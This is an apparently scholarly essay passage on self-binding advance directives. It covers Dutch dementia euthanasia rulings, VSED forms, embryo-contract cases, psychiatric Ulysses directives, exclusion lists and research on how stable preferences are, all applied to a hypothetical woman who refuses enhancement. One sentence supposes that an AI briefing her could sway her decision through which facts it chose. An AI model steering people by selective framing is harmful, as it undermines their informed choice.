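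The version she updated in 2015 was ambiguous. She wrote that she wanted euthanasia "when I think the time is right" and trusted that it would take place "at my request", but also that she did not want to live in a nursing home for people with dementia. By early 2016 she was living in such a home and had lost the capacity to decide about euthanasia. She wandered the corridors day and night, hammered on doors until her hands hurt, and said up to twenty times a day that she wished to die.

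Two independent doctors agreed that her case met the legal criteria. In April 2016 the nursing-home doctor put a sedative in her morning coffee without telling her what was about to happen. The patient sat up while the doctor was giving her the lethal medication, and her family held her down while the doctor finished.

Four bodies then judged the same document and the same movement:

- The regional review committee thought the directive could mean either euthanasia on admission to a nursing home or euthanasia at a moment she would choose herself. It also thought that she might have been resisting, and that any doubt about this should have made the doctor reconsider.
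- The medical disciplinary court agreed that the directive was ambiguous and said the doctor should at least have tried to talk to the patient. It gave her a warning, the lightest sanction.
- The criminal court acquitted her in September 2019. It read the directive alongside what the patient had told her family and doctors, and found her meaning clear. Asking for oral confirmation was pointless, in its view, because she no longer understood what euthanasia was.
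- The Supreme Court, ruling in April 2020 to settle the law, agreed that a doctor may interpret a directive in context. It added that a patient's later words or behaviour may still be a reason not to carry one out.

After that ruling, the review committees changed their guidance to allow a doctor to sedate a patient before euthanasia if agitation is likely. According to *Euthanasia in Dementia* (Marijnissen, Chambaere and Oude Voshaar, 2022), a doctor may rely on a directive only if nothing in the patient's present behaviour contradicts its wording or intention. These rules are compatible only if some resistance, such as flinching from a needle, is not evidence about whether the patient wants to die. Someone has to distinguish such resistance from behaviour that does contradict the directive, and a sedated patient can give very little evidence either way.

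A second safeguard is that the patient must be suffering unbearably, so an old directive alone is not legally enough for euthanasia if she is contented. On moral grounds, Asscher and van de Vathorst would follow even a contented patient's directive, because she decided while competent that avoiding dementia mattered most. Many Dutch doctors would refuse. Before the trial, 220 of them declared in newspaper advertisements that they would never perform euthanasia on someone unaware of it.

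Belgium largely avoids the conflict. Marijnissen and colleagues explain that a conscious patient there must be competent and repeat the request immediately beforehand, so a directive cannot replace that request for a patient with late dementia. Quebec has accepted advance requests since October 2024. A person with a serious, incurable illness that will take away her capacity can describe, while still competent, the symptoms that should mean it is time to act. But if she expresses a refusal when that time comes, the statute requires others to respect it, even though she can no longer decide.

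Quebec's rule would protect Ana in case three. The Dutch rule probably would too, if enhancement law had an equivalent of its unbearable suffering requirement, because she is content as she is. But enhancement is by definition not a remedy for suffering. Without such a requirement, the people holding her down would have only the old document to justify enhancing her.

### Reaching for food

Some people with dementia directives want to refuse spoon-feeding, which raises the same conflict without requiring anyone to carry out a procedure. Margot Bentley, a retired Canadian nurse, had asked for "no nourishment or liquids" if she became incurably ill. Her daughters objected to spoon-feeding, but her nursing home continued it for years, partly because she had not said what to do if she still opened her mouth and swallowed.

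*New VSED Advance Directive* (Pope, Brodoff and colleagues, 2025) presents a form meant to prevent this. "VSED" stands for voluntarily stopping eating and drinking. On the form, the writer states what carers should do if she appears to want food or drink after they have stopped offering it. In most American states such a gesture has no legal force, because the patient lacks capacity. Where a state lets people revoke a directive without capacity, Pope and colleagues say the writer can add a Ulysses clause telling carers to ignore the gesture. An English court would probably strike out such a clause.

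They also give a moral argument in four parts for thinking that the directive survives the gesture:

1. The patient has not revoked it. To revoke something, a person must understand what it is and that she is revoking it.
2. She has not changed her mind. That would take a new belief or attitude about living into advanced dementia, and wanting a drink is neither.
3. She is not a different person. Families hold one memorial for one life, and go on visiting the uncle they have always known.
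4. Her desire is not a value, or even a choice. The directive expresses values she formed with far more thought, so it deserves more weight in respecting her as a person.

The first two points seem right about what revoking a decision and changing one's mind involve, but they don't show that carers should withhold the drink. Dresser's objection about the burden on the patient still applies, because thirst is just as unpleasant whether or not reaching for a drink counts as a revocation. The third point answers those who think dementia creates a new person, but not those who think an old decision can lose authority even though the person is the same. The argument for withholding the drink therefore depends mostly on the fourth point, which repeats the dispute between Dworkin, Jaworska and Shiffrin over whether a simple wish can outweigh a considered value.

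English law offers another reply to the first point. Mrs W did not revoke her refusal either, and Poole still found that it had lapsed. In a legal system, behaviour can end a refusal even if the person did not understand what she was doing.

Pope and colleagues call this a "morally significant conflict" and warn against claiming to have solved it for good. As a fallback, they propose minimal comfort feeding, in which patients get only enough food and drink to prevent discomfort. Patients fed this way live for weeks or a few months, whereas those who get as much as they can comfortably take may live for years. Minimal feeding largely meets both demands because hunger and thirst come in degrees, so Ana could have something similar only if the treatment came in stages.

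Their second point also applies to case two, since Ana can reach for the treatment without holding any view about enhancement. But unlike a patient with advanced dementia, she might recover enough to say whether she has changed her mind.

### Agreements about intimate matters

Courts usually enforce a contract according to what the parties intended when they signed it, so someone who later regrets the deal must perform it or pay damages. An unforeseeable event can sometimes release them, but a change of mind almost never does. In *Binding Future Selves* (Louisiana Law Review), Matsumura (2014) identifies a group of American cases in which courts departed from this rule when the agreement concerned parenthood or family life.

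In *A.Z. v. B.Z.*, a couple froze embryos during fertility treatment. The clinic's form asked what should happen to the embryos if they separated, and the wife wrote that they should go back to her for implantation. Her husband signed. They later had twins and then divorced, and he objected when she wanted to use the four remaining embryos. In 2000 the highest court in Massachusetts found that the form was not a binding agreement between them. It added that even a clear agreement could not compel someone to become a parent against his will.

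Courts elsewhere reasoned in similar ways. New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled that either partner may change their mind until someone uses or destroys the embryos. In Iowa, the embryos stay frozen until both partners agree on what to do with them. A Pennsylvania court would not enforce a couple's promise to raise their children as Jews, citing people's freedom "to question, to doubt, and to change one's convictions". New York's highest court, however, enforced a couple's embryo consent form in 1998.

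Matsumura traces the reasoning to the legal scholar Anthony Kronman, who distinguished disappointment from regret in 1983. A man who gains less from a contract than he hoped is disappointed, but can still see why he signed. He feels regret if he no longer sees any sense in what he agreed to, as might happen after a religious conversion. Kronman thought that forcing a man who felt such regret to carry out the contract himself would be a kind of self-enslavement, though the man might still owe damages.

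Matsumura objects that this does not explain why the later self should win. The husband's promise and his later refusal were both about having children, so neither was obviously more central to who he was. Following his later wish also defeated the plans his wife had made relying on his promise. Matsumura argues that people understand their lives as continuing stories, and that being able to commit themselves is part of this, so courts need another reason to refuse to enforce such promises.

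One possible reason is that enforcement would have imposed parenthood on someone unwilling. In both the Massachusetts and the New Jersey cases, the partner who did not want to become a parent again won. If that was the judges' reason, the rulings help Ana most in case three, where others want to use her old consent to enhance her against her will. They help her less directly in case one, because holding her to a refusal does not force any procedure on her.

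Ana's position at sixty is also stronger because nobody has arranged their life around her promise, as the wife in Massachusetts had. Even if Ana had paid a provider to promise never to treat her, Kronman's distinction would suggest a limited remedy. She might lose a deposit she had pledged or have to compensate the provider for its costs, but a court would have little reason to stop her from getting the enhancement.

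## How have real self-binding schemes worked?

The courts in these cases dealt with documents that were already in dispute, but a few legislatures have set up schemes in advance for people who want to bind themselves. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) describes a man who would like to use one. P is a 48-year-old former electrician who has been in hospital about twenty times. During one manic episode he lost everything in his flat, including his bed. He knows the early signs, which include fast speech, "bible-bashing" and talking about philosophical questions. For three years he has asked doctors to detain him as soon as these signs appear, even though he says he hates being detained. But at that stage he refuses treatment and seems to be in control, so the doctors wait until he is much worse.

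### How a Dutch directive works

The Netherlands has had legal rules for such requests since 2008. The current rules are part of a law on compulsory mental health care that took effect in 2020. A directive goes through these stages:

1. **Writing.** A patient aged at least 16 who has decision-making capacity writes the directive with the professional treating them. According to Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, it must describe when compulsory treatment should start, what the treatment should be, how long it may last and when it must stop.
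2. **Checking.** An independent doctor confirms that the patient has capacity. Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025), in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, point out that Dutch law does not require this check for other advance directives. The document must also name a contact person and state how long it is valid.
3. **Triggering.** Somebody who knows about the directive notices the signs it describes and asks for treatment to begin.
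4. **Review.** A second independent psychiatrist assesses the case, and a judge decides whether to authorise treatment.
5. **Cancelling.** The patient can change or withdraw the directive at any time while they have capacity, as Slabbers, in *De Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg*, explains.

The main advantage for someone like P is that he can set his own threshold for treatment. A Dutch judge must ordinarily find that a mental disorder is creating a risk of serious harm and that compulsory care is a proportionate last resort (Nauta and Meynen, 2025, *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*). A directive can describe an earlier point for treatment, before the patient meets the usual standard of harm.

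It is less clear how far a directive can bind a patient who still has capacity. Gergel and Owen report that the 2008 rules allowed treatment without a finding that the patient had lost capacity. Nauta and Meynen write that, under the present law, professionals must respect a competent patient's objection unless the patient's life is in danger or other people are at serious risk. A directive therefore seems to have most of its force after the patient has lost capacity.

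### Why few people use it

van Melle and Scholten (2023) and their colleagues interviewed seven patients who had directives, thirteen professionals who had worked with them and one policy expert. They had trouble finding even seven patients, because very few people in the Netherlands have completed a directive. Some professionals had never heard of the scheme, and others thought that drafting a directive took too much work for something that might fail in a crisis.

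Interviewees described several problems. One patient's directive asked for medication immediately on admission, but her outpatient team did not tell the ward about it until a week later. When another patient was becoming ill, her sister warned the clinic, but staff replied that they had seen the patient the day before and nothing was wrong. A third patient's directive allowed for "a bit of excitement", which left her unsure where normal excitement ended and the illness began.

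The ordinary court procedure is also slow. A public prosecutor prepares the petition, a medical director appoints an independent psychiatrist, and a care manager drafts a treatment plan before the judge sees the case. Scholten and colleagues say that authorisation based on a directive can take more than four weeks, while a patient can become seriously ill in a few days. They have proposed that a judge hear the patient and decide within 24 hours. A draft Dutch reform, explained in Internetconsultatie.nl's *Memorie van toelichting*, would introduce a shorter procedure and allow temporary compulsory care before the judge rules.

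Directives can help without reaching a judge. Some patients agreed to treatment when someone reminded them of what they had written, and the policy expert said having a directive gave some people enough peace of mind to continue treatment voluntarily. The patients interviewed rarely raised the objections that ethicists find most serious, such as the difficulty of allowing for a change of mind. But they had all chosen to write a directive, and three of the seven worked for mental health institutions, so their approval is weak evidence of what people who decided against the scheme would think.

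### England and Jessica

England has no equivalent of the Dutch scheme. The Mental Health Act 2025, which became law in October 2025 and is coming into force in stages, provides for "advance choice documents", in which people record their wishes about future mental health care. Health bodies must arrange help for people who want to write one, and clinicians must take the documents into account. But a written request to be detained does not authorise detention. Professionals must still find that the legal criteria are met. The Act also tightens those criteria by requiring a risk of serious harm, which may make it harder to treat someone like P as early as he wants.

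A written request can still influence the decision. *Ulysses looks back* (Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues, 2026) gives the first published account of a patient's experience before, during and after the use of a self-binding directive. "Jessica", a widow in her fifties with two children and bipolar disorder, wrote hers with a psychiatrist in London in 2021. In it, she described how she behaves when she has lost capacity and asked to be admitted to hospital if she became "psychotically manic". Clinicians in the pilot project spent a little under two hours on average drafting and finalising each directive.

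When Jessica began to relapse, she at first agreed with the plan, but as her mania worsened she rejected it and said she had written it while depressed. That was partly true, since her psychiatrist had postponed a drafting meeting because of her low mood. But the document also contained a later note, in her own words, saying her thinking had cleared, and a psychiatrist's assessment of her capacity. Doctors detained her. Almost a year later, she said she wanted professionals to follow the wishes she had expressed when well, and she kept the self-binding clause.

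At least thirteen professionals dealt with Jessica during the crisis, but only two used her document to plan treatment. Both worked in a team whose psychiatrists had taken part in the project.

Jessica's approval afterwards is stronger evidence than Captain Ahab's thanks to the sailors, because she had also asked for the treatment beforehand. Together, her request and her approval show that her wishes when well were stable. Still, both express only the view she held when well, and the researchers chose her case partly because she was willing to publicise it. The justification for overruling her while she was manic depends on her loss of capacity as well as on her later approval.

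### What people with bipolar disorder say

A much larger study, *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel and colleagues, 2021), analyses an online survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list in 2017. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed it, 77% said it was definitely or probably a good idea for a person to want their care plan respected "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness".

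The survey then asked for reasons. Of the 565 people whose answers the researchers analysed, 463 (82%) endorsed self-binding, 37 (7%) were ambivalent and 65 (12%) rejected it. Among those who endorsed it, 411 (89%) said that illness predictably distorted their thinking. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as a lower risk of suicide. Some in the majority might have agreed with Jessica, who compared mania to another personality taking over.

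The sample was far from representative. The charity wrote to about 20,000 people, and only 5.6% completed this questionnaire or a parallel one for carers. About 87% of the 565 were white British, 71% were women and two-thirds had a degree or similar qualification. The question began by saying that "some people think" self-binding is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. Ambivalent respondents were also much less likely to explain their answers than those with a firm view, so the 77% from the first question is probably a better measure of support in the sample than the 82%.

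The 65 who rejected self-binding had several reasons, and some gave more than one:

- Thirty-three had practical worries. A person might change their mind while well and forget to update the plan, for example. One respondent had a controlling family and was afraid of being committed to a plan for ever.
- Twenty-six thought that their judgments while ill could be valid. One enjoyed being manic, felt productive and did not expect to convince a psychiatrist that this was worth protecting.
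- Twenty-six saw a threat to their autonomy or rights. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," one wrote, and claimed the right to make bad decisions.
- Six feared that an old plan would stop doctors from giving the right treatment.

Gergel and colleagues think the majority's answers ease the worry that doctors might enforce a directive too early, while the patient still has capacity. Respondents described a definite shift when they became ill. But people can tell that they were well in March and manic in May without knowing which day in April they lost capacity. Gergel and Owen themselves say that the onset is usually gradual. They also cite a study in which 97% of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity, but those patients were already ill enough to be in hospital, and P wants doctors to act sooner than that.

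### Binding someone who still has capacity

Much of the academic dispute concerns this early stage. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 articles on the subject. Supporters argued that self-binding promotes autonomy and wellbeing, prevents harm, improves relationships, can both justify and reduce coercion, and has support among the people affected. Critics argued that it reduces autonomy, that capacity is hard to assess, that the ill person may have a different identity, and that the schemes face legal and practical problems and could cause harm. Both sides appeal to autonomy, but supporters usually mean a person's control over her life as a whole, while critics mean her freedom to refuse treatment now. The review recommends pilot schemes for directives that take effect only when the person loses capacity, with independent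 review and support for people writing them.

Standing and Lawlor (2019), in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, want to go further. They are concerned with people who are "spiralling", meaning that they show signs of an approaching relapse but can still pass a capacity test. Ulysses himself might pass one. He could explain that everyone who has tried to reach the Sirens has died, and that he accepts the risk because he wants to be the first to survive. Standing and Lawlor give four arguments for holding such a person to an earlier directive:

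1. Competence comes in degrees. A spiralling patient may be competent enough for most purposes and still less competent than when she wrote the directive. Doctors could compare the two levels or demand a higher level than usual before letting her override it.
2. The directive protects what matters most to her, such as her relationships and reputation, which a relapse could destroy.
3. The restriction is temporary. If a man is about to cross a damaged bridge and cannot hear a warning, we may stop him long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. Doctors may likewise treat the patient until they can tell whether she has really changed her mind.
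4. Failing to help can be as wrong as doing harm. Doctors have a duty of care, and the patient asked for help because she foresaw this situation. Ignoring her request could amount to neglect.

The first argument would justify too much on its own. Grief, poor sleep or a few drinks can make anyone less competent than she was a few days earlier, but we don't usually let her earlier decisions override her current ones. Standing and Lawlor agree that their arguments need to work together. The third does most to limit what the others allow, because it requires that the patient be free to change or cancel the directive once she is stable.

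Standing and Lawlor illustrate the difference with a man called Jack. In one version, Jack makes an appointment and calmly tells his doctor he wants to cancel his directive. In the other, he has stopped taking his medication, the police have arrested him, and he first announces his change of mind when his psychiatrist arrives to treat him. They would accept the first change of mind and be suspicious of the second. They propose asking whether he has rationally reconsidered the plan behind the directive or merely has a strong desire to avoid treatment.

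This is a sensible test for most cases, but it may fail the people in Gergel's survey who worried about forgetting to update a plan. Someone might reconsider carefully in January, put off the paperwork and begin to relapse in June. Standing and Lawlor would reduce the risk by reviewing directives frequently, setting time limits on treatment and involving a trusted third party. They would also restrict directives to people who have relapsed before, and to treatments that have already worked for them.

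Ana at sixty is like Jack at his appointment, and she isn't approaching a relapse. If she calmly says she has reconsidered her refusal, even Standing and Lawlor's approach would let her cancel it.

### Casinos and guns

Other schemes bind people whose capacity nobody doubts. In 1996 Missouri set up a statewide list for people who wanted casinos to keep them out. Anyone who joins agrees that entering a casino in the state will count as trespassing. More than 6,000 people had signed up by 2004, according to LaBrie, Nelson and colleagues (2007) in *Missouri casino self-excluders*. The ban was originally for life, but the state now lets people apply to leave the list after five years.

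The bans were never very secure. Nelson, Kleschinsky and colleagues (2010), in *One Decade of Self Exclusion*, interviewed 113 people four to ten years after they had joined the list. Half of those who had tried to enter a Missouri casino had succeeded. Most participants still gambled less than before, and the researchers attributed the benefit more to signing up than to enforcement. The study had no comparison group, so it is hard to know how much the list helped. People tend to join when their gambling is at its worst, and some would have cut down anyway. But the finding suggests that a formal commitment can help a person keep a resolution even when others enforce it badly. Ana's refusal might have helped her in this way in her thirties and forties, without anyone having to overrule her at sixty.

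Several American states let people put themselves on a list that bars them from buying guns, mainly so that they cannot get one quickly during a suicidal crisis. The delays before removal are short. In Washington State, a person must wait at least seven days after signing up before asking to be removed. In Virginia, the police remove the name 21 days after the person asks. Virginia's rule protects people better in the long run, because someone who signed up in Washington a year ago has already waited the seven days and can ask to be removed in the middle of a crisis.

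Few people have signed these lists, although the idea appeals to some of those at risk. In *Willingness of Mentally Ill Individuals to Sign Up for a Novel Proposal to Prevent Firearm Suicide* (Vars, McCullumsmith and colleagues, 2017), 46% of the 200 psychiatric patients surveyed said they would join one. As with the Dutch directives, people seem much more likely to approve of the idea than to complete the form.

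### What Ana's refusal lacks

| Commitment | What the person expects | How long it restricts them | How they can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch directive | Another episode of illness | Up to the limit written in it | Withdraw it while they have capacity |
| Missouri casino list | A return of the urge to gamble | At least five years, formerly for life | Apply after five years |
| Washington gun list | A suicidal crisis | Until they leave the list | Ask, at least seven days after signing |
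| Virginia gun list | A suicidal crisis | Until they leave the list | Ask, then wait 21 days |
| Ana's refusal | A request for enhancement | For life | She tried to rule this out |

People who join these schemes expect a particular kind of episode, usually because they have had one before. P knows what he does when he is manic, and a gambler knows what happened last time. Ana at thirty had never wanted enhancement, so she had no earlier lapse to learn from. She predicted that she might ask for it, but if her values had changed for good by sixty, her request would not come from a temporary episode that she could wait out.

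The length of the restriction also matters. Compulsory treatment under a Dutch directive lasts for a limited period, and a person can leave Virginia's gun list in three weeks. Missouri's original ban shows that a state can run a lifelong scheme for competent adults, but the state later dropped the lifelong rule. Gamblers on the list could also drive to a casino in a neighbouring state. If one AI controlled access to enhancement, Ana would have no such alternative. She would also lose more than a barred gambler does, since the enhancement might have improved the rest of her life.

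The biggest difference between Ana's "even if I later ask" and the current schemes is that hers leaves her no way out. Each of them lets a competent person leave eventually, though some make her wait. If Ana had written "if I later ask, make me wait 21 days and ask me again", her refusal would have restricted her only briefly and left her a way out. It still wouldn't have been tied to a foreseeable episode, but that would matter much less, because a mistaken prediction at thirty would delay her by only three weeks at sixty.

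## How much do people's wishes change over years and decades?

Whether Ana at thirty can safely make decisions for her sixty-year-old self depends partly on how much people's wishes usually change. Most of the evidence comes from seriously ill patients whom researchers questioned several times over weeks or months.

### Seriously ill patients

Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 studies with 5,711 patients. Researchers had asked the patients at least twice about matters such as resuscitation, where they wanted to die, or whether living longer mattered more to them than comfort. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their wishes at least once. In another study, researchers asked patients only twice over six years, and fewer than a quarter changed their goals. A 2026 review,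 *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients*, describes what appears to be the same study as showing considerable shifts.

Among the better studies in the new review, each extra round of questions was associated with a rise of about seven percentage points in the share of patients who changed their wishes. Murali and colleagues take this as evidence that wishes are highly changeable and that infrequent questioning misses many of the changes. They point out that earlier reviews, which had concluded that such wishes are mostly stable, relied on studies with two rounds of questions a short time apart.

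But the way they counted could produce much of this rise by itself. Suppose no patient ever really changes her mind, but one answer in ten is a slip because she is tired or misunderstands. If there are two possible answers, 18% of patients will seem to have changed after two interviews, and 52% after seven interviews, the most in any of the studies. That is also a rise of about seven points per interview. Comparing only the first and last answers would give 18% however many interviews there were. The count also includes patients who change their minds and then change back, although a document they signed at the start would match their wishes at the end. A few studies had the opposite fault and counted patients they lost touch with as stable.

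Slips probably don't explain all of the changes, because some were associated with patients' health, mood or understanding of their prognosis. In one trial, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards wanting aggressive treatment. These influences matter less for Ana, a healthy woman deciding about enhancement, so the rates in the review probably overstate how quickly her wishes would change.

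Even within one group of patients, wishes can look more or less stable depending on how researchers measure them. Etkind, Lovell and colleagues (2020), in *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, followed frail older people in London for 24 weeks after an acute illness. At the start, 82 people, with a median age of 84, rated the importance of six aims from 0 to 4. The researchers treated a rating as stable if it changed by no more than one point. The importance of extending life was stable for 61% of participants, and the other five aims, which included comfort and independence, were stable for 80% to 86%. But when asked which aim mattered most, 82% changed their answer at least once.

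These results are compatible, since someone who cares a great deal about both comfort and independence may put either first on a given day. A standing refusal is like the question about what matters most, because it ranks one value, such as leaving one's mind as it is, above everything enhancement might offer. Ana could therefore reverse her refusal after only small changes in how much she valued each.

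People's reasons may last longer than their choices. Eneslätt, Helgesson and Tishelman (2021), in *Same, same, but different*, asked 52 mostly older Swedes what would matter to them at the end of life. Participants ranked their ten most important items from a deck of 37 cards, plus any they wrote themselves. When they repeated the exercise 5.5 to 12 months later, a median of 60% of their top ten appeared again, compared with about 27% expected from choosing at random among the 37 cards. One participant's top priority changed from "To have my teddy bear with me" to "To be entitled to euthanasia".

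The researchers studied twelve participants' explanations in detail. Some had chosen different cards for much the same reasons, and the reasoning seemed steadier than the rankings. If that holds for enhancement, a refusal that gives Ana's reasons would be a better guide to her later wishes than "never enhance my mind" alone. It would also help anyone who follows Carter in asking which of her reasons still apply.

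Very old people are largely missing from this research. Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, found 39 studies of older people, 34 of which followed them over time. Only two specifically recruited people over eighty. Most of the studies took place in North America or Europe, and they focused mainly on people's preferences about particular treatments rather than their broader values.

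### People who have signed a directive

A Dutch study is a closer comparison for Ana, because its participants had put their wishes in writing and nearly all lived at home. Van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues followed members of two associations from 2005 to 2011 in *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (2018). Of these members, 4,463 belonged to a right-to-die society and 1,263 to a Christian patients' association whose directive asks for proper care but rejects futile treatment and any deliberate ending of life.

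Every eighteen months, the researchers asked participants whether they had been through a major event, such as a change in their health, a death or the birth of a grandchild. If they had, the researchers asked whether it had changed their views about the end of life. Between 1.2% and 1.6% of the right-to-die members said it had, as did 0.4% to 1.1% of the Christian group. A further 1% to 2% were unsure. The rest said their views were unchanged or had become stronger.

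The researchers admit that their method may overstate stability, because they asked people whether their wishes had changed instead of comparing their answers to the same detailed questions over time. People can misjudge this, and some of Etkind's participants expected their preferences to stay the same while their questionnaire answers were changing. The Dutch study also lost participants who left their association, and members who had come to reject its views would have had good reason to leave.

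In each period, between 6.3% and 10.1% of the right-to-die society members altered a directive or wrote a new one, several times the share who said their views had changed. Some may have been making their old wishes more precise, and others may have been replacing an old form, since the society published new versions during the study.

Even with these faults, the study is evidence that people who care enough to sign a directive tend to keep the same general outlook for several years. The two groups disagreed sharply about the end of life, so the stability was not limited to one set of beliefs. But if 1.4% of people changed their views every eighteen months, and everyone was equally likely to change each time, about a quarter would have changed at least once after thirty years. Nobody followed these people for that long, and their average age at the start was already 68 in one group and 60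 in the other.

### Six and a half minutes of film

Watching a brief video can also change what people want for their future. In *Advance directives for future dementia can be modified by a brief video*, Volhard, Jessen and colleagues (2018) asked 185 healthy women in Germany to imagine having advanced dementia and then falling dangerously ill. The five illnesses ranged from pneumonia that antibiotics could cure to a coma that would require continuous artificial feeding. Each woman rated her willingness to be treated from 0 to 4. Another 93 women, who imagined being physically frail but mentally sound, were on average more willing to be treated.

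The 185 women then watched one of two six-and-a-half-minute films about the same woman with dementia, both taken from the same documentary. One showed everyday tasks she could no longer manage, while relatives described what she had lost. The other showed what she could still do. Afterwards, women who had seen the more positive film were more willing to have treatment, by 0.45 standard deviations. This means that if we picked one woman at random from each group, the one who had seen the positive film would give the higher rating about 62% of the time. The difference was clear only for antibiotics and for surgery on an artery about to burst, the two treatments most likely to lead to a full recovery.

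Despite the study's title, the women rated imaginary cases and did not sign or change any directives. Nobody answered the questions a second time without seeing a film, so it is unclear whether the positive film raised willingness, the negative one lowered it, or both. The researchers did not test whether the effect lasted. A woman's earlier ratings predicted her later ones far better than the film she saw did, so most women probably kept much of their original view.

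Videos have had larger effects on patients facing real decisions. *Association of Communication Interventions to Discuss Code Status With Patient Decisions* describes a trial in which 246 hospital patients with advanced heart failure heard a description of the possible goals of their care. Half also saw a six-minute video and received a checklist. In that half, 68% preferred to go without cardiopulmonary resuscitation, compared with 35% of the others. *Advance Care Planning in Patients with Primary Malignant Brain Tumors* reports a trial of 50 brain tumour patients in which 91% of those who heard a description and saw a video chose comfort care, compared with 22% of those who only heard a description. That trial was small, and its assessors knew which patients had seen the video.

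These experiments suggest that accurate information is not enough for an informed refusal. Both German films showed the same real woman, and viewers of either would have learned true things about dementia, but the filmmakers selected different truths. Someone deciding whether to refuse enhancement for life should therefore see the case for it as well as the case against it. It also matters who selects the information, because a company selling enhancements and a church opposing them could each make an honest film and push viewers in opposite directions. An AI that briefed Ana before she signed could also sway her by which facts it chose.

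### From youth to old age

None of these researchers asked about enhancement or compared the same person's wishes at thirty and at sixty. Some studies do track personality over such long periods, but personality traits are different from wishes.

*Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) followed up 1,208 Scottish people whose teachers had rated them at about fourteen on six characteristics, such as perseverance and self-confidence. Sixty-three years later, 174 of them rated themselves on the same characteristics, and most also had someone who knew them well rate them. In a direct comparison, the teachers' ratings did not reliably predict any of the later ones. An analysis that allowed for differences between types of rater found some stability in one characteristic, steadiness of mood. Teachers and spouses may judge people quite differently,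 so the direct comparison probably exaggerates how much the participants changed.

Harris and colleagues also summarise earlier studies, three of which appear below. The correlations measure how well people kept their places relative to one another. A correlation of 1 would mean they kept them perfectly, and 0 would mean their early scores did not predict their later ones.

| People studied | First assessment | Last assessment | Correlations for different traits |
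|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaiian schoolchildren | Age 6 to 12 | About 40 years later | 0.00 to 0.29 |
| Harvard graduates | About age 22 | About age 67 | 0.19 to 0.38 |
| Men first tested in middle age | About age 47 | About age 77 | 0.28 to 0.74 |

People seem to keep their rank relative to others better from middle age onwards than from childhood or early adulthood, though the studies used different tests and covered different lengths of time. Ana's thirty years fall between the last two rows. A correlation of 0.3 means the early scores account for only about 9% of the later differences between people. On that evidence, Ana's personality at thirty would be a weak guide to her personality at sixty. Her conviction about enhancement could still be the same, since a shy person can become outgoing without changing her religion or politics.

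Population averages also change with age. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, combined eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands. Between the ages of 15 and 90, average extraversion fell by 0.78 standard deviations and openness to experience by 0.54, while conscientiousness rose by 0.48. Of the 32 characteristics whose averages they tracked, the importance people gave to religion changed least with age.

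That is mildly reassuring for someone who refuses enhancement on religious grounds, because religion was the closest thing in the surveys to a deep conviction. But the average would not move if equal numbers of people found and lost faith, and many of them might still want to revoke what they had signed.

### Predicting one's own change

People may also expect to change less than they will. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson asked more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68 how much they had changed in the past ten years or would change in the next ten. At every age, people remembered more change than people ten years younger predicted, so 28-year-olds, for example, remembered more than 18-year-olds predicted. The pattern held for personality, preferences such as favourite food, and values such as security and success. For values and preferences, the gap was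 smaller among older people but still present in those over fifty.

Quoidbach and colleagues did not follow anyone for ten years to see whether the predictions came true. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that the older group may have remembered too much change. The researchers had tried to rule this out with a separate survey that tested 3,808 Americans twice, about a decade apart. On a scale where higher numbers mean less change, the Americans' actual change scored 0.52, remembered change 0.51 and predicted change 0.65, so people seemed to remember change accurately but predict too little of it. But the American survey used a different questionnaire and different people, as Jarrett points out, and the researchers made this check only for personality. Their evidence about values, which matter more to Ana, still depends on memory.

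The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a second objection, which Berreby reports. Suppose each of someone's five favourite things has a 30% chance of changing within ten years. She should expect one or two changes, but her best guess about each item is that it will stay the same. If people looking ahead answer "the same" for all five, they will predict no changes, while people looking back will remember 1.5 on average. The two groups would then differ even if nobody had false beliefs about change.

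Quoidbach and colleagues partly answered this by asking another 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person", without naming any trait, and the gap remained. Other findings complicate the explanation. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, young adults thought they had become more open and outgoing over the past ten years but expected no further change, which roughly matches how those traits develop on average. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* reports that recalled and expected change vary between cultures.

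Wright and colleagues instead asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a typical life. The respondents rated personality traits as more stable than nearly everything else on the list, but in the long-running surveys, traits changed about as much as many of the other characteristics. People therefore probably underestimate how much personality changes. The evidence that they underestimate changes in their own values is weaker, and nobody in these studies predicted their future wishes about enhancement.

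Ana foresaw that she might ask for enhancement, but by writing "even if I later ask" she judged any such request a mistake before knowing the reasons for it. That makes sense if she believed at thirty that her values had finished developing, as Quoidbach and colleagues think most people believe at every age. At sixty, Ana could make the same error by choosing an irreversible enhancement because she assumes she will still want it at seventy-five.

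## Should a refusal expire unless it is renewed?

Someone who expects her values to stay the same has little reason to reread a refusal she signed at thirty. A sunset and renewal rule would give her a reason by making the refusal lapse after a fixed period unless she confirmed it. Austria and Portugal apply such a rule to medical directives, while France and Belgium tried one and dropped it.

### How long directives last

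In Austria, a refusal of treatment binds doctors if the patient has had full medical advice and signed it before a lawyer, a notary or another qualified official. It stays binding for eight years, or for less if the patient chose a shorter term, according to the government's guide *Living will* on oesterreich.gv.at. To renew it, the patient needs another medical consultation. In 2019 Austria raised the term from five years to eight, including for existing directives.

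| Document | How long it lasts | What it takes to keep it in force |
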